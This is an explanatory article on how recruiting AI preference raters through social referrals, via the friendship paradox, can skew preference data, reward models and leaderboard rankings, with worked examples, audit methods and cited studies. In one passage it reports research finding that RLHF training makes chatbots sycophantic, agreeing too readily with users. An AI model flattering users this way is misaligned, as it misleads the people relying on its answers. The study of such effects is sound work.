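People send more invitations to some contacts than to others. In *Which friends are more popular than you?*, Bagrow, Danforth and Mitchell (2017) tested whether the friendship paradox depends on how close two people are. They selected about 90,000 customers from nine months of billing records at a mobile phone company in western Europe. They ranked up to 100 of each customer's contacts by the number of calls and texts the customer sent them. A person's degree was the number of different people they called or texted.

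Across all contacts the paradox was clear: 76.8% of customers had fewer contacts than their own contacts had on average. (Bagrow and colleagues compare this with 74% in Feld's study, but 74% is Feld's hypothetical figure for representative friends. The measured one was 55%.)

The paradox disappeared when each customer was compared with the person they contacted most. Customers had 166.3 contacts on average (median 120), while the people they contacted most had 154.2 (median 116). Only 48% of customers had fewer contacts than the person they contacted most. People lower in a customer's ranking had more contacts on average. The best-connected person in a customer's circle was less likely than chance would predict to be among the seven or so people the customer contacted most.

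The small reversal at the top of the ranking may be partly due to the researchers keeping only customers who used their phones often, which probably raised the 166.3 figure. The rise as you move down the ranking is stronger evidence because it compares contacts with other contacts.

The same trend appeared on Twitter. Bagrow and colleagues ranked the 15 accounts mentioned most by each of 3,300 users who had between 50 and 500 followers. The median number of followers was about ten times as high for the fifteenth-ranked accounts as for the top-ranked ones. One plausible reason is that people with many contacts have less time for each, so they are more often acquaintances than best friends.

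If referrals work the same way, the bias they add depends on how far beyond their close friends people go when inviting others. A rater who can invite only one person and picks a best friend will add little friendship-paradox bias, but one who uploads an address book or sends a link to every former colleague will reach the distant contacts who produce most of it. Mercor's schemes allow both, but no study has compared how many contacts the raters recruited in each way have. Paying a bonus for each recruit, with a high limit on the number of recruits, gives people a reason to invite more than their close friends.

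### Invitations that go only one way

The calculations so far assume that if one person could invite another, the second could also invite the first, which is often false. Thirty colleagues might send a link to a well-known radiologist who would send links to only two people. Each person then has two degrees, the number of people who would invite them and the number of people they would invite.

*Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks* (Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues, 2019) works out the mathematics for Twitter, where people can follow someone who does not follow them back. There are four possible comparisons, because one can look at the people someone follows or at their followers, and count either group's followers or the accounts it follows. Whenever these counts vary from person to person, the people you follow have more followers than average, and your followers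 follow more accounts than average. The other two comparisons hold only if people with more followers also tend to follow more accounts. In that case, the people you follow also follow more accounts than average, and your followers also have more followers than average.

The same mathematics applies to invitations. If someone picks an invitation at random and looks at who received it, then

- the mean number of people who would invite the recipient = mean + (variance of that number)/mean
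- the mean number of people whom the recipient would invite = mean + covariance/mean

The covariance is positive if people who would receive many invitations would also send many, and negative if they would send few. The mean is the same in both lines because every invitation has one sender and one recipient.

Suppose that in the population of 1,000, the 200 connected people each receive invitations from 30 others but send only 2, while the other 800 each receive 5 and send 12. Invitations sent and received both total 10,000, so the mean is still 10. Connected people again receive 60% of the invitations, so a project like this would oversample well-known people. But the average recipient would send only 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 invitations, fewer than the population mean of 10.

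On Twitter, people who follow more accounts also seem to have more followers. Hodas, Kooti and Lerman (2013) found that the paradox held for more than 98% of users, and confirmed it for both friends and followers. In the data that Lee and Jo report, the followers of random users had about 1,400 followers, nearly as many as the 1,600 for accounts that random users followed. People who could receive many job referrals may also send many, but a busy specialist could easily be an exception.

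A rater's over-representation depends on how many people could have invited them, so an auditor needs to ask raters for that number. If the auditor in this example instead asked how many people each rater would invite, the 200 most over-represented people would answer 2 and appear to be the least connected. Any correction based on those answers would make the bias worse.

### When the paradox vanishes

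If everyone has the same number of ties, as in the ring of five people, the variance is zero and both averages equal the population mean. This would be roughly true if a project's raters all came from small teams of the same size where everyone knows everyone else.

The average number of ties for a random friend of a random person also equals the population mean in a less strict case, where people have different numbers of ties but every tie joins two people with the same number. Lee and Jo give the example of separate groups of different sizes in which everyone knows everyone else in their group. If one group has 4 members and another has 31, each person's friends have exactly as many ties as that person does. Picking ties at random would still favour the larger group, since it has 465 ties and the smaller one has 6. An organiser could avoid that bias by choosing people at random from a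 full list and asking each for one friend, but with such a list the organiser could invite the chosen people directly.

The bias also shrinks as a project recruits more of its population. The 60% figure assumes that the recruiter hires only a small part of the 1,000 people. Only 200 of them are connected people, so if the recruiter hires 500 raters, at most 40% can be connected. If all 1,000 join, the share is 20%, as in the population. A company recruiting among a few hundred specialists in a rare language may hire enough of them to reduce the bias, but one looking for 500 raters among millions of graduates will not.

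## Testing whether connected people prefer different answers

Connected people make up 20% of the 1,000 potential raters but 60% of the people a recruiter reaches by following random ties. The more their choices differ from other people's, the more this overrepresentation skews the preference data.

### From a difference in taste to a bias

Suppose 40% of the less connected people prefer answer A to answer B, and 70% of the connected people do. Support for A in the whole population is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%, so most people prefer B. Among people reached along random ties, support for A is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 58%, so most of them prefer A, even though every rater answered honestly.

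The same calculation works for any trait. As in Feld's calculation, the mean among the people reached is the sum of degree × trait divided by the sum of degrees. Subtracting the population mean leaves

shift = (covariance of degree and trait)/(mean degree)

The covariance is the mean of degree × trait minus the mean degree times the mean trait. For a choice between two answers, the trait is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if they prefer B. In the example, the mean of degree × trait is 0.8 × 5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 30 × 0.7 = 5.8, and the mean degree times the mean trait is 10 × 0.46 = 4.6. The covariance is 1.2, and dividing it by the mean degree of 10 gives 0.12, or 12 points. Feld's formula is the special case in which the trait is degree, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

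When a trait rises with degree (the number of ties a person has), the people reached through ties have more of it than the population on average. Eom and Jo named this the generalized friendship paradox in 2014, according to Lee and Jo. If the trait falls with degree, the people reached through ties have less of it on average. If the two are uncorrelated, their average matches the population's, however unequal people's numbers of ties are.

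With only two groups, the shift is the extra share of connected people (60% − 20% = 40 points) multiplied by the gap between the groups' preferences. In the table, support for A in the population stays at 46% while the gap varies.

| Less connected people who prefer A | Connected people who prefer A | Gap | Support for A measured through ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 46% | 0 points | 46% |
| 44% | 54% | 10 points | 50% |
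| 40% | 70% | 30 points | 58% |
| 52% | 22% | −30 points | 34% |

Any gap above 10 points changes the winner. A negative gap makes B look more popular than it is, which exaggerates its lead but doesn't change the winner. If only 30% of raters came through ties, the shift would be 30% as large. A 30-point gap would then move support for A from 46% to 49.6%, and the gap would have to exceed 33 points to change the winner.

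Lee and Jo also write the shift as the correlation between degree and trait, times the standard deviation of the trait, times the ratio of the standard deviation of degree to its mean. For a choice that divides people roughly evenly, the standard deviation of the trait is about 0.5. The ratio for degree is 1 in the example, so the shift is about half the correlation, and a correlation of only 0.24 produces a shift of 12 points. On a network where degree is as unequal as on Facebook in 2011, a correlation of about 0.16 would produce the same shift, so even a weak link between popularity and taste can matter.

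These figures assume that invitations follow ties picked at random. If each member instead invites one friend at random, a person's chance of an invitation depends on how many other friends their friends have. Someone whose two friends have 5 and 10 friends scores 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.3, compared with an average of 1. The shift is then the covariance between this score and the trait. In the three arrangements of the 1,000 people, support for A would be 46% if people knew only others in their own group, 58% if ties formed at random and 66% if the less connected people knew only connected people.

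The two methods can even give different answers about whether a trait is over-represented. Lee and Jo describe a study by Evtushenko and Kleinberg of Facebook friendships at 100 American institutions, where the trait was the share of a user's friends of the user's own gender. At nine of the institutions, picking random ties raised the average but picking random friends of random users did not.

### Traits that rise with the number of ties

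Activity is the best-known example. Hodas, Kooti and Lerman (2013), in *Friendship Paradox Redux*, counted the posts of 3.4 million Twitter users over two months in 2009 and found that 88% posted less than the average of the accounts they followed. They checked whether spammers explained the result, and one method of removing them raised the figure to 93%. Users who posted more also tended to have more followers and to follow more accounts. In *Network Weirdness*, Kooti, Hodas and Lerman (2014) found a correlation of 0.19 between posting and the number of accounts followed. The correlation between posting and the number of followers would better indicate who gets reached, and it may be higher, since the 2013 study describes that relationship as especially strong.

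Happiness has a weaker link with popularity. In *The happiness paradox*, Bollen, Gonçalves and colleagues (2016) used software to score the mood of up to 3,200 posts from each of 39,110 Twitter users who had at least 15 mutual followers. They found that 58.5% of users were less happy than their friends were on average, compared with 50.1% when they reassigned the happiness scores at random. Scoring moods by software is error-prone, but *Sentiment Paradoxes in Social Networks* (Zhou, Jin and Zafarani, 2020) found a difference in the same direction on LiveJournal, a blogging site where users label their own posts with a mood such as "cheerful" or "angry". There, 55.1% of users were less positive than their friends' average, compared with 50.1% after random reassignment. Positive users had more friends but were hardly more active.

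The links between traits and ties range from very strong to nonexistent:

| Trait | People and ties | Correlation with number of ties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | Physicists and their co-authors | 0.79 | Lee and Jo |
| h-index, a measure of citations | Computer scientists and their co-authors | 0.36 | Lee and Jo |
| Number of posts | Twitter users and accounts they followed | 0.19 | Kooti and colleagues |
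| Happiness | Twitter users and mutual followers | 0.11 | Bollen and colleagues |
| Number of votes | Users of the news site Digg and accounts they followed | 0.10 | Kooti and colleagues |
| How widely others shared a user's posts | Twitter users and accounts they followed | 0.00 | Kooti and colleagues |

The figure for papers is high partly because every joint paper can add co-authors. Bollen and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of friends, so their figure is not strictly comparable with the others. If preference between two answers were as closely related to degree as posting was on Twitter, recruiting along ties in the 1,000-person example would shift an evenly divided choice by roughly 10 percentage points, or slightly less. If the relationship were as weak as the one for happiness, the shift would be roughly 5 or 6 points.

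Preferences between answers are yes/no traits, and the closest analogue in these studies is whether someone used a particular hashtag. For each of the 1,153 most popular hashtags in a sample of Twitter users from 2014, Alipourfard and colleagues compared the share of all users who had used it with the average share among the accounts a user followed. The difference was largest for #ferguson, about protests in Missouri, at 3.1% of all users and 12.1% of followed accounts. Of the hashtags, 865 looked more common than they were, most of them only slightly. Others looked rarer, including #oscars, whose users had fewer followers than average.

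All these hashtags came from the same people and the same network, yet the shift varied in size and direction. Preferences about AI answers could vary in the same way. Well-connected raters might prefer shorter explanations of code but have the same taste in poems as everyone else, so finding no difference on one kind of question would not rule out bias in the rest of the dataset.

### The shuffle test

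A figure such as 88% can mislead, because most people can fall below their friends' average on a trait that has nothing to do with friendship. Suppose one person in ten has some trait, purely at random, and everyone has 30 friends. About 96% of people then have at least one friend with the trait. The 86% of people who lack the trait but have such a friend are below their friends' average. But the friends have the trait as often as everyone else, so recruiting people through their friends would cause no bias.

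Kooti and colleagues found a real case of this. They measured the share of each Twitter user's links that led to YouTube, a trait they did not expect to affect whom people follow. Even so, 98% of users had a lower share than the mean of the accounts they followed, while only 43% were below the median.

Their shuffle test separates real patterns from ones that a lopsided distribution produces by itself. It keeps every tie in place and randomly reassigns the trait values among people. This removes any link between a person's trait and their number of ties, and any similarity between friends, but leaves the distribution of the trait unchanged. If most people still fall below their friends' average, the distribution is enough to explain the result. On Twitter and Digg, most paradoxes survived the shuffle when the researchers compared users with the mean of the accounts they followed. Most disappeared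 when they used the median, so the original median results reflected real patterns in who followed whom.

A second version of the test swaps values only between people with about the same number of ties, which keeps the link between trait and degree but largely removes the similarity between friends. In this version, the activity paradox shrank greatly on Twitter and vanished on Digg. Much of the paradox therefore came from active users following other active users, rather than from active users having more ties. Such similarity does not affect the average of people reached along random ties, which depends only on the covariance of trait and degree. The 88% for Twitter activity therefore overstates the effect of recruiting along ties.

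The two measures diverge in the results of Bollen and colleagues, who separated happy users with happy friends from unhappy users with unhappy friends. In the unhappy group, 66.6% of users were less happy than their friends' average, compared with 57.8% in the happy group. But happiness in the unhappy group fell slightly as the number of friends rose (correlation −0.05). Recruiting along ties within that group would probably reach people no happier than average, and perhaps slightly less happy.

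*The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence* (2024) tests whether people are less susceptible to influence than their friends, meaning less likely to pass on content they have seen from others. In Twitter data about the 2020 US presidential election, 54.1% of users were less susceptible than their friends' average, according to Lee and Jo. When the researchers rewired the ties at random but kept everyone's number of ties, the figure was 67.2%, so real users were in this position less often than chance would predict. People reached along random ties were still more susceptible on average than the population, and this comparison is the relevant one for recruitment. The pattern reversed for links that people shared without first seeing them from others, with friends sharing fewer on average.

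To apply the shuffle test to the shift, an auditor calculates the shift from raters' degrees and choices, then randomly reassigns the choices among the raters, perhaps 1,000 times, and recalculates the shift each time. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffles give a shift as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each rater's choices have to stay together during the shuffle, because 50 choices by one person shouldn't be counted as if they came from 50 people.

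### What is known about AI raters

No published study appears to have recorded how many people AI raters know and compared this with the answers they prefer. The nearest work, *Graph-Preference Learning*, tests a correction for friendship-paradox bias on simulated networks and on preference data for language models. Its summary reports smaller performance differences between language groups after the correction, but mentions no survey of raters' ties. Simulations can show that a correction works if well-connected people prefer different answers from other people, but not whether this is true of real raters.

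The best evidence on people who give online feedback comes from the question-and-answer site Quora, where users can downvote answers they think are wrong or poor. Iyer and Cashore, in *Friendship Paradoxes and the Quora Downvoting Paradox*, analysed four weeks of these votes from 2016. They found that most people who had received a downvote had at least as many downvotes as the people who had downvoted them. Typically, the person had one downvote, from somebody who had none, often because the voter had written few or no answers.

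The result reversed when Iyer and Cashore kept only people who had written at least three answers in the period. Among these writers, most of a typical person's critics received more downvotes than that person. The median critic had also written four more answers than that person. Quora hides downvoters' names, so retaliation can't explain why the critics received so many downvotes.

The study shows that the choice of population can reverse a result. An auditor who tests only a project's most prolific raters could find a pattern that does not hold for all participants, or miss one that does. The study can't show that active critics have unusual taste, because it measured how active they were, not which answers they liked.

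People disagree about AI answers, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the PRISM study as evidence that preferences are subjective and depend on context. Results can also depend on which raters are counted. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Neither finding concerns how many social connections people have.

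Without direct evidence, one can ask whether connected raters differ in ways that might affect their preferences, such as experience, age or heavy use of AI. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among people who used Claude, 76% ranked it in their top three for trust, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but did not use it. Experience may have changed people's opinions, or people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to use it. The survey question was about named products, so raters comparing two unlabelled answers might show a much smaller difference, or none.

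Even a difference that large would have a limited effect if connected workers differed from others only in experience. In the 2015 map of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the share of workers with more than a year's experience was 9 points higher among connected workers than among the others. If experienced workers preferred answer A by 35 points more than newcomers did, matching the gap in trust in Claude, connected workers would prefer it by only 0.09 × 35, or about 3 points, more than other workers. In the 1,000-person example, the gap had to exceed 10 points to turn a 46% minority into a majority.

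Age seems likely to affect what people ask more than how they judge the answers. Zou found that the share of people who used AI for coding fell by 4.1 percentage points with each decade of age, and the share who used it for work or study fell by 5.7. Creative, personal and companionship uses showed no significant trend with age. If connected raters were five years younger than others, their share using AI for coding would be only about 2 points higher, so the mix of prompts would hardly change. It is also unclear whether connected raters are younger.

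Heavy AI use might have a larger effect, because people who know many AI raters may well use chatbots more than their neighbours do. Nobody seems to have measured this. Popular raters could also have distinctive tastes for reasons unrelated to experience, age or use, such as being more outgoing. The proxies give some reason to expect a small bias, but they can't replace asking raters about their ties.

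### Running the test

The test needs each rater's degree, meaning the number of people who could have invited them when they joined, and their choices on a common set of questions. The simplest design gives everyone the same pairs of answers. If raters have already judged different pairs, the labels A and B mean something different in each pair, so the auditor needs a feature that all the pairs share, such as whether the rater chose the longer answer, the blunter one or the one that cited sources. Picking a few features in advance is best, because a test of 20 features at the usual 5% significance level will find about one difference by chance.

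The auditor then fits a regression, a line that estimates how much the chance of choosing A changes with each extra tie. The slope of the line gives the bias directly:

shift = slope × (mean degree of people reached through ties − mean degree of the population)

In the 1,000-person example, support for A is 30 points higher among people with 30 ties than among people with 5, or 1.2 points per tie. People reached through ties have 10 more ties than average, so the shift is 12 points, as before. If the relationship is curved, the formula still works as long as the raters in the test represent the target population. Referred raters alone don't represent it, because they underrepresent people with few ties and exclude people with none. The auditor should include raters who came through open advertisements or recruit a separate group for the test.

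The first regression should leave out age, country and experience. If connected raters prefer short answers only because they are younger, the sample still favours short answers, and a regression that adjusts for age would hide the problem. A second regression that includes these characteristics is useful for choosing a remedy. For instance, if the slope disappears once age is included, an age quota might be enough.

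Raters who work under the same conditions or belong to the same referral chain may also make similar choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of independent raters who would give the same precision. If raters come in chains of 10, the members of each chain have similar degrees, and the correlation between their choices is 0.1, the auditor could need 1.9 times as many people as with independent raters. The analysis should treat each chain as a unit, which is possible only if the project recorded who referred whom.

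The number of raters required depends mostly on the size of the gap. The next table assumes independent raters, two groups of equal size and one choice per person. It uses 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of finding a gap when none exists, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the stated size.

| Support for A in the two groups | Raters needed in each group | Shift in the 1,000-person example |
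|---|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | 42 | 12 points |
| 44% and 54% | About 390 | 4 points |
| 50% and 55% | About 1,565 | 2 points |

Only a fifth of the example population is connected, so a random sample would produce unequal groups, and detecting the largest gap would take about 130 people in total instead of 84. Careless answers also increase the number of people needed. If a fifth of all answers were chosen at random, the measured rates would be 42% and 66% instead of 40% and 70%, and two equal groups would need 67 people each. The auditor can estimate how common careless answers are by showing some raters the same pair twice.

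Reporting an interval is more informative than saying only whether the gap is significant. With 42 people in each group and observed support of 40% and 70%, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 50 points. In the example, this means a shift of 4 to 20 points, so the study would show that a bias exists but leave its size very uncertain.

The same applies when a test finds no clear difference. Suppose an auditor compares 400 connected raters with 400 others and sees a gap of 1 point. The interval runs from about −6 to 8 points, which in the example allows a shift of at most about 3 points if every rater came through ties, or 1 point if 30% did. With 40 people in each group, the same gap would be compatible with a shift of about 9 points, enough to make the 46% minority look like a majority.

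## Tracing the skew into a reward model or a ranking

In the 1,000-person example, recruiting along ties makes 46% support for answer A look like 58%. A reward model or a leaderboard then converts that percentage into a score, and training can magnify the error.

### From votes to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's score minus B's score is the natural logarithm of A's votes divided by B's votes. The difference is ln(46/54) = −0.16 in a fair sample, which puts B slightly ahead, but ln(58/42) = +0.32 among raters reached through social ties, which puts A ahead.

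On Arena's chess-style scale, which multiplies the same logarithm by about 174, −0.16 becomes −28 points and +0.32 becomes +56, a swing of 84. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena in early May 2026. By the same formula, a model with a 50-point lead wins 57% of votes. Arena does not recruit voters through social ties, so this comparison only illustrates the size of the swing and is not evidence that Arena's ranking has such a skew.

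Most real swings would be smaller. If 30% of raters were recruited through social ties, measured support would be 49.6%, a swing of 25 Elo points. A leaderboard also averages over many kinds of question, which shrinks the swing. If every rater was recruited through ties, but well-connected people's tastes differed from other people's on only a tenth of the questions, support for chatbot A over chatbot B would rise from 46% to 47.2%, a swing of about 8 Elo points.

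Training can make the error larger. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for the chatbot that training aims to produce:

chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × exp(score/β)

β sets how closely the new chatbot must stay to the old one. If the old chatbot gave A and B equally often, then with β = 1 the new one would give A 46% of the time after training on the fair votes and 58% after training on the skewed votes. With β = 0.1, which lets training move the chatbot much further, it would give A 17% and 96% of the time, so a 12-point error in the votes would become a 79-point difference in what users see. Real training only approximates this formula, but a developer who trains hard on a reward model has more reason to worry about a small skew than one who trains lightly.

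*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in examining why chatbots agree too readily with their users. In its idealised setting, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training shifts answers in the direction of the raters' systematic bias, in that case a preference for answers that share the user's opinion. A taste common among well-connected raters should shift answers in the same way.

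### More raters do not remove the bias

The standard error measures how much a result would vary by chance from one sample to the next. For a share p measured on n independent raters, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The table assumes that raters are reached by following ties in a much larger population with the same mix of people as the example.

| Raters | Standard error | 95% interval for support for A | Bias |
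|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 48% to 68% | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 55% to 61% | 12 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 57% to 59% | 12 points |

The true figure is 46%, which lies outside all three intervals. With 100 raters, B still has about a 4% chance of winning by luck, which would give the developer the right answer. With 10,000 raters, that chance is practically zero, so the larger sample makes the wrong result more likely.

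A random sample of 17 people would have a typical error of 12 points, about the same as the 10,000 raters recruited through social ties. If 30% of the 10,000 came through ties and the rest were a fair sample, the bias would be 3.6 points, about the typical error of a random sample of 190 people. A developer with money for more raters would therefore gain more by spending it on better recruitment.

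Leaderboards such as Arena publish confidence intervals with their scores, as Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) note in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. These intervals measure random sampling error among the kind of people who vote, and they would be just as narrow if those people differed from the public.

Skew is most likely to change a ranking when the models are closely matched. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change a ranking. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so an ordinary skew of that size would usually have much less effect. But a lead that depends on so few votes could also depend on who happened to hear about the project.

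### When connected raters also do more of the work

So far each rater has counted equally, but most training methods give more weight to raters who supply more labels. Suppose connected raters each give three times as many labels as other raters. They are 60% of the people reached along ties, so they supply (0.6 × 3) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4), or about 82%, of the labels. Support for A becomes 0.82 × 70% + 0.18 × 40%, or about 65%.

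| Raters | Labels from connected people | Support for A | Score gap | Leaderboard points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample, equal effort | 20% | 46% | −0.16 | −28 |
| Fair sample, connected people label three times as much | 43% | 53% | +0.11 | +20 |
| Reached along ties, equal effort | 60% | 58% | +0.32 | +56 |
| Reached along ties, connected people label three times as much | 82% | 65% | +0.60 | +104 |

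Unequal effort among raters can change the winner even in a fair sample. Giving every rater the same total weight would lower the 65% to 58% but leave the 12-point bias from recruitment.

Some people contribute far more than others on public sites. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models that did not change during that time. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, more than 20 times as many per voter as the rest. The researchers could identify voters only by network address, so some of these voters may be whole offices or universities.

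The skew is milder in 3D Arena, where visitors compare computer-generated 3D objects. *3D Arena* (2025) reports a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2, with 3.7% of users casting more than 50 votes each. Those users must have cast at least 12% of all votes. The paper describes this as broad engagement without a few dominant voters.

Chen and colleagues also found that heavy voters, those with at least ten earlier votes, were 2.6 percentage points more likely than others to call both answers bad when judging the same pair of models in the same month. Among all voters, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 1.7 points a month. But when voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend during 2024.

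That stability matters for the friendship paradox because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If connected raters were simply harder to please, they would mark down both answers and the comparison would come out much the same. Their harshness would matter for 1-to-5 ratings or thumbs-up buttons, where raters judge each answer separately.

### What anonymous votes leave out

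Developers often pool all comparisons and drop any record of who made them. The pooled votes show the overall share of people who prefer one answer over the other. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous choices between two answers determine the average preference but not the structure of the disagreement behind it.

Correcting a skewed sample requires knowing who cast which votes. Suppose a developer knows that connected people make up 20% of the population but cast 60% of the votes, and that 58% of all votes went to A. If 70% of connected people and 40% of the others chose A, support in the whole population is 46%. If 30% of connected people and all of the others chose A, the vote total is the same, but support in the population is 86%. Other combinations that fit the same votes put support anywhere between 19% and 86%, so the developer can't tell whether to adjust A's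 score up or down.

Disagreement causes a second problem, which would arise even in a perfect random sample. Shirali and colleagues divide people into types, each with its own scores for the answers, and argue that a single chatbot for everyone should aim for the highest average score. They then prove that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal which answer that is. Their example has three equally common types of reader, who score summaries of different lengths:

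| Summary | Readers who love long ones | Readers who love short ones | Readers who slightly prefer medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average score, but it beats short with 50.3% of the votes, because the first and third types each choose medium 73% of the time and the second type does so 5% of the time. By symmetry, medium also beats long. A vote shows which answer someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it. The readers who love short summaries score short 3 points above medium and choose it 95% of the time, so doubling that gap would add less than 5 percentage points.

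The standard methods favour answers according to the votes they receive. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, favours the answers most likely to beat a typical alternative. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. Across 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys, changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking of options in 306 questions and the top option in 136.

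Keeping a code for each rater helps with this second problem. A developer who can tell when two choices came from the same person can estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. The correction can in principle be complete if every type of person judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, an open model, on comparisons from three simulated types of user who liked long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous votes matched the true average score in 89.6% of test cases. One trained on pairs where all three types agreed reached 93.9%.

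None of this corrects for who joined. Suppose the readers who slightly prefer medium summaries are well connected, and recruiting through social ties raises their share of raters from a third to 60%. Medium would then win 59% of votes against short. Even a method that recovered the raters' average scores perfectly would choose medium, because short's average among these raters would be only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. To recover the population's average, the developer also needs to know how likely each person was to join.

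Asking raters to rank three or more answers would also help. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, researchers need such rankings to identify hidden types of rater, because they cannot do so from choices between two answers. But a ranking would not show how many people could have invited the rater. To find that out, the developer needs a code that links each person's judgements to the recruitment records. The code also lets the developer count people instead of labels.

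Public data often lack such a code. The recent Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed come without voter identities, so the researchers had to treat each vote as coming from a separate user. Privacy is a good reason for caution. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct for individual raters' biases, recommends treating the identifiers and the estimated biases as personal data. Records of who invited whom deserve at least as much care, since they also reveal people's friends and colleagues.

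### Studies that changed who does the judging

Apart from the simulations in *Graph-Preference Learning*, no published study appears to have varied how many ties raters have and measured the effect on a model. Other studies have changed or compared raters in different ways, which gives some idea of how much a change in raters can affect a model or a ranking.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether each rater gave similar scores to prompts with similar meanings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, which is why so many majority verdicts flipped when the researchers dropped the most inconsistent raters. Age, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a quota on those traits would not have prevented the shift. The researchers did not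 train a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, traced the effect into trained models. They changed only who judged which items, keeping the same people, workload per person and number of judges per item. Software used each person's past judgements to predict how they would rate new items, then assigned people to items to push the overall result in a chosen direction. Everyone's judgements were honest, and the trained model received no information about who made them.

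One set of tests used DICES, a collection of judgements on whether chatbot conversations are safe. The largest increase came when 104 people each judged three conversations. The model trained on the steered assignment flagged 63 percentage points more new conversations as unsafe than models trained on assignments that ignored past judgements (95% interval 48 to 77). In a second split of the same data, the increase was only 5 points. Two larger designs gave increases of 9 and 6 points, and the interval for the 6-point increase included zero. An earlier comparison for the second of these designs, against two other ordinary assignments, had found a difference in the opposite direction.

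The results were steadier for video clips of road hazards, which 48 people had rated. Steering upwards raised the model's predicted hazard by 3.6 points out of 100, and steering downwards lowered it by 3.5. Fixing half of the assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored past judgements, cut the gap between the two models from 7.0 points to 2.8.

These effects came from a deliberate attempt to steer the results, using detailed knowledge of each person's opinions. Referral recruitment isn't designed to steer them, so its effect would probably be smaller than the largest of these. But the study shows that a model can pick up a skew in its judges even when participation counts and gender quotas look perfect.

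Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a more ordinary comparison in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the same pool of chatbot answers, then fine-tuned separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings, using equal amounts of data from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than models trained on men's.

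These comparisons replace one group entirely with another. In the 1,000-person example, recruiting along ties raises connected people's share by 40 points rather than 100. If connected and less connected people differed as much as liberals and conservatives did in this study, and the effect grew in proportion to the share, the trained model would shift by about 2 points. The handling of disagreement had a larger effect in the same study, where keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority's rating.

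Rankings of whole models can also depend on who votes. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people through Prolific to compare 28 chatbots. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over. Referral chains that brought in mostly younger people could therefore change a ranking.

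Other rankings barely change from one group of voters to another. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found that people ranked chatbots' persuasiveness in dialogue in nearly the same order whatever their age, gender or politics. Every age group up to 70 scored at least 0.93 for agreement with the overall ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are presumably a little too high, because each group's own votes seem to count towards the overall ranking. Even so, a skew towards any of these groups would have done little harm.

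Working backwards from a finished reward model to its raters is much harder. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on opinion questions. It had each model score every possible answer and compared the scores with the replies of different groups of people. On questions from the PRISM study, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The order of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On American survey questions, the models' scores were closest to the answers of Southerners and people with less formal education.

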